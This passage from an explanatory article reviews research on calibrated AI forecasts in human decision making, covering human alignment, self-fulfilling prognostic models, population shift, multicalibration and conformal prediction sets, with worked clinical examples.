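| Art | 0.058 | 0.084 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.085 | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Income | 0.298 | 0.109 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People with AI help did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, which had the best alignment. This fits the theory, but four tasks are too few to establish it. On the income task, which had the worst alignment, people came within 0.1 points of the AI, while on the art task they fell 4.7 points short despite much better alignment. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

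*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI forecast and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show, making the pile look redder or blacker than it was. Of the 703 participants, 302 supplied data for recalibration and the rest played in four groups of about 100.

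Participants whose first guess was not the best one were more likely to correct it in the two better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. However, choosing different cards changed the quality of participants' own evidence as well as alignment. The fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its cards were selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but its forecasts were multicalibrated to participants' confidence. Its participants made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group, and the evidence of a gain was weak when their first guess had been wrong. Multicalibration had reduced the largest violation of alignment only from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more thorough correction might help more.

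Alignment also makes a good policy easier to learn, according to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). With perfect alignment, the best policy sets one threshold on the AI's forecast for each level of the person's own confidence. A doctor with two levels of suspicion would have to learn only two thresholds. Without alignment, the doctor might have to learn what to do for every combination of suspicion and forecast.

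Suppose someone has four levels of confidence, sees 100 different forecasts and makes 10,000 decisions. Ignoring constants, their total regret compared with the best policy can be at least 2,000 in the worst case without alignment. With perfect alignment, one method limits it to about 600. In data from two human studies, including the card game, assuming perfect alignment could speed up learning even when alignment was only approximate.

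### Combining the two judgements automatically

A system can combine a person's answer with the AI's forecast instead of leaving the final decision to the person. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study systems in which the person gives only an answer, such as "sick", without a probability. They prove that the combined forecast can remain calibrated for the groups that the AI distinguishes, but generally not for those that the person distinguishes. A doctor who is 60% sure and one who is 95% sure both answer "sick", so the system cannot tell these cases apart.

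Another approach is to assign each case to either the person or the AI, which requires the system to identify where each does better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible to do perfectly if the person relies on information that the system cannot observe. In the clinic, software without data on who has a fever cannot identify the patients for whom knowing about the fever would change the doctor's decision.

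### Do people act on calibrated probabilities?

The guarantee assumes that people choose the best response to the forecast. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that nothing ensures this, even where theory prescribes a single best use of the forecast. When people have no information that the model lacks, automation should lead to the best decisions, but an organization may still want a person in charge for liability reasons. It then has to persuade that person to rely on the forecast.

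Calibration alone may do little to persuade people to follow forecasts. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 150 and 175 people, in which participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, or to approve a loan. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it barely changed how closely decisions followed the forecasts or how much people said they trusted them. This was not a severe test, because average errors of 6 to 9 percentage points are hard to notice over 20 forecasts.

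The researchers then adjusted the calibrated forecasts using prospect theory, which describes how people perceive probabilities. People tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. With the setting used in the study, a forecast of 15% feels like about 21%, so a doctor who treats patients above 20% risk would treat one who should go untreated. To offset this, the researchers reported the number that would feel like the calibrated forecast. For example, if 90% feels like 80%, they reported 90% when the calibrated forecast was 80%.

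In both experiments, decisions correlated significantly more strongly with these adjusted forecasts than with the calibrated ones. But Nizri and colleagues did not measure how good the decisions were. The adjusted forecasts are also miscalibrated, so they could mislead anyone who takes them at face value.

Exaggerating an AI's confidence can also make people's predictions more accurate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people would respond to an AI's advice. They then altered the AI's stated confidence to improve people's final predictions. Across four tasks, people could do better when the stated confidence was too high, probably because they otherwise gave good advice too little weight.

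People can also learn to correct a miscalibrated forecast themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. They received feedback after each of 50 answers:

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 answers | Correct judgements, last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
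| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants adapted equally well to confidence that was standard, too high or too low. Reversed confidence, where a higher number meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder to adapt to, and 44% of the participants given it did not learn to use it. But the standard condition was not a calibrated baseline, because the way Li and Steyvers generated the numbers implies that the AI was right about 95% of the time when it reported 60% confidence. The task was also easier than most real decisions, because feedback was immediate and participants had no useful evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's.

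The best forecast for a decision may not be the best one for teaching. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images showed cancerous blood cells. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then took a test without it. During practice, some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly near 0% or 100%, and others saw only the predicted label.

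Only the cautious probabilities improved the novices' own calibration. The mean squared gap between their forecasts and the actual frequencies fell from 0.063 to about 0.041. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The novices who saw the cautious forecasts therefore seem mainly to have learned to make less extreme forecasts, not to recognize cancer better.

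### When the decision changes the outcome

A forecast of death or recovery depends on the treatment the patient will receive, unlike the clinic's forecast of whether a patient is already sick.

Suppose a hospital has always treated everyone with a certain disease, and 60% of patients with type A and 20% of those with type B die. Because the treatment is unpleasant, the hospital decides to withhold it from patients whose forecast risk of death is above 50%, assuming that they will not benefit. But the treatment does help them, and without it 80% of patients with type A die.

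The old forecast of 60% is now too low. If the hospital refits the model to the new data, the forecast for type A becomes 80% and is calibrated again. Treatment would save 20 in every 100 type A patients, but the new forecast makes the decision look right, because four out of five of these patients die.

The usual measures of forecast quality improve as well. With 100 patients of each type, the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.80 and the squared error of the calibrated forecasts falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Outcomes have become easier to predict because more patients of type A die.

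The mistake is to use a forecast of the outcome as if it were a forecast of the treatment's effect. The choice depends on two probabilities, the risk with treatment and the risk without it:

| Type | Risk of death if treated | Risk of death if not treated | Deaths prevented per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 5 |

If the hospital can treat only 100 of the 200 patients, treating type A results in 85 deaths and treating type B results in 100. Choosing the patients with the best outlook therefore leads to 15 more deaths. The calibrated forecasts under the new policy are 80% for type A and 20% for type B. They describe untreated patients of one type and treated patients of the other, so the hospital cannot learn from them how treatment affects either type.

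More data collected under the new policy cannot correct this, because the hospital no longer treats anyone with type A. The hospital needs either records from before the change, with good reason to think the patients and their other care were comparable, or a randomized trial.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook and no longer receive it, although they would benefit most because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Their survival gets worse, and the model separates them from the other patients even better than before.

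Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start using it. They study the case of two types of patient who all received the same care before the model's introduction. If the new policy changes outcomes, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on what it replaced:

| New policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
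| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row covers a common use of forecasts, such as giving cholesterol drugs to people whom a model puts at high risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, fewer of these people have heart attacks, so the model becomes worse at separating people who have one from people who don't, and its AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would be ending a successful policy.

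They also prove that a model in this setting can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if the new policy leaves the outcome frequencies unchanged. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions, but it can still be useful when the decision affects something other than the predicted outcome. For example, if a treatment does not affect survival, withholding it leaves a survival forecast calibrated and spares patients the side effects.

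Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that change what they predict. In that field's terms, the hospital's 80% forecast is stable, because refitting it to the outcomes that result from its use would not change it. Stability does not make the policy good, since the forecast would be just as stable if treatment could have saved every one of those patients.

Under some policies, any single forecast becomes wrong once someone acts on it. Suppose a drug reduces a patient's risk of a heart attack from 30% to 20%, and a doctor prescribes it whenever the forecast is at least 25%. A forecast of 25% or more is too high, because the patient gets the drug and the risk falls to 20%. A lower forecast is too low, because the patient goes untreated and the risk stays at 30%. If the doctor keeps refitting the model, the forecast will alternate between 20% and 30%. Giving two forecasts, 30% without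 the drug and 20% with it, solves the problem because both remain correct whatever the doctor decides.

### When the population changes

Calibration depends on the mix of patients. The clinic's forecast of 30% for everyone was calibrated because half of its patients had a 10% risk and half had a 50% risk. Suppose the clinic opens a branch where 800 of the 1,000 patients have a normal blood count and a 10% risk, and 200 have a high count and a 50% risk. Only 180 of these patients (18%) are sick, so the 30% forecast is too high. The branch treats everyone and loses 820, although it would lose 720 by treating no one.

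A predictor that gives the two groups forecasts of 10% and 50% remains calibrated at the branch. It leads the branch to treat only the patients with a high count, for a loss of 420. Multicalibration gives this protection whenever the mix of groups changes but the frequencies within them do not. Take groups that do not overlap and together cover everyone, and let w_S be the share of group S among the new cases with forecast v. The new frequency of the outcome in that level set is

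Σ_S w_S × E[y | p(x) = v, x in S] = Σ_S w_S × v = v

since the shares add up to 1. Ordinary calibration ensures only that the average over groups equals v for the old shares, so errors that used to cancel may no longer do so.

The protection depends on choosing groups that capture the change. For example, calibration within groups based on odd and even arrival dates does not help when the mix of blood counts changes. The two blood-count groups are not always enough either. In an earlier example, a new test divided the patients with a high count into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 90%. If four-fifths of the high-count patients at another branch belonged to the higher-risk group, their overall risk would be 74% instead of 50%.

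Some changes alter the frequencies within every group. Suppose an epidemic triples the number of sick patients relative to healthy ones, without changing how the illness affects the blood count. Among patients with a normal count, there used to be one sick patient for every nine healthy ones. Now there are three, so the risk rises from 10% to 25%. For patients with a high count, it rises from 50% to 75%. Both forecasts are now too low, and the clinic should treat everyone. If the clinic knew the cause and size of the change, it could correct the forecasts by tripling the odds, but it could not learn either from the old data alone.

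A clinic can use its records to detect a change in the mix of blood counts before it learns any outcomes. It usually can't tell that risks within the groups have changed until new outcomes arrive, which may take months. Hullman and colleagues note that organizations often keep people in charge because people may be able to adapt when conditions change. It is still unclear how well people recognize changes that a model misses.

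### When the aim is to limit losses

Some decision-makers would accept a worse average result for a limit on their loss that holds with high probability. A prediction set may serve them better. It is a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with at least a stated probability.

Suppose a patient has infection A with probability 70%, B with probability 26% or C with probability 4%. Three drugs are available:

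| Drug | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C | Expected loss | Limit that holds with at least 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 20 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The first drug has the lowest expected loss. But a doctor who wants the lowest limit on loss that holds with at least 95% probability should choose the second, because its loss is 3 for both A and B, which together have a probability of 96%.

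The doctor can reach this decision from the prediction set {A, B} without knowing the separate probabilities. The three drugs' largest losses within the set are 10, 3 and 5, and the doctor chooses the drug with the smallest of these, 3. The loss is at most 3 whenever the set contains the true outcome, so the probability of staying within this limit is at least the probability that the set contains the true outcome.

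Simeone proves that this method gives the best possible limit with the right prediction set. For any drug, the outcomes for which its loss does not exceed its 95% limit have a total probability of at least 95%, so they form a valid prediction set. The drug's largest loss within that set is no more than the limit, so some prediction set gives the best drug's limit.

An unnecessarily large set can lead to a worse choice. If the set also included C, the doctor would choose the third drug, with a limit of 5 instead of 3. However, the limit does not restrict losses in the remaining cases. The second drug's loss is 20 for the 4% of patients with infection C, so it would not suit someone mainly concerned with avoiding disaster.

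Anyone with calibrated probabilities for all the outcomes could construct the set directly. But full calibration may need an impossible amount of data when there are many outcomes. Conformal prediction can construct sets from any predictor, even a badly calibrated one, as follows:

1. Take 99 past cases that played no part in training the predictor, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome.
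2. Find the 95th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than that.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.8, the set includes every outcome with a forecast of at least 20%, which gives {A, B} for the patient above. The new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the set has at least a 95% chance of including the true outcome. This requires the new patient to come from the same population as the past cases. Poor forecasts make the sets larger but do not invalidate the guarantee.

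The probability is an average over patients, so it can hide differences between groups of patients, just as calibration can. The sets could contain the true outcome for all of 900 patients but for only half of another 100, and the overall rate would still be 95%. According to Hullman and colleagues, no method can guarantee the stated probability for each patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Some methods guarantee it within chosen groups, but they need more data.

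Hullman and colleagues also describe a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues, separate from their work on partly calibrated forecasts. Suppose a cautious person knows only the prediction set and how often such sets contain the true outcome, and wants the best limit on loss in the worst case consistent with that knowledge. The optimal choice is then the action whose maximum loss within the set is smallest.

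The set leaves out information that someone needs to get the best average result. The set {A, B} does not show that A is much more likely than B, so it gives no reason to prefer the first drug. Such a person also has no single correct way to use the set. In the studies that Hullman and colleagues review, some people checked whether the set contained their own answer, while others considered only the outcomes in the set. Prediction sets were only slightly more helpful than a list of the most likely outcomes with their probabilities. Even for unfamiliar kinds of image, where the sets helped most, they raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points.
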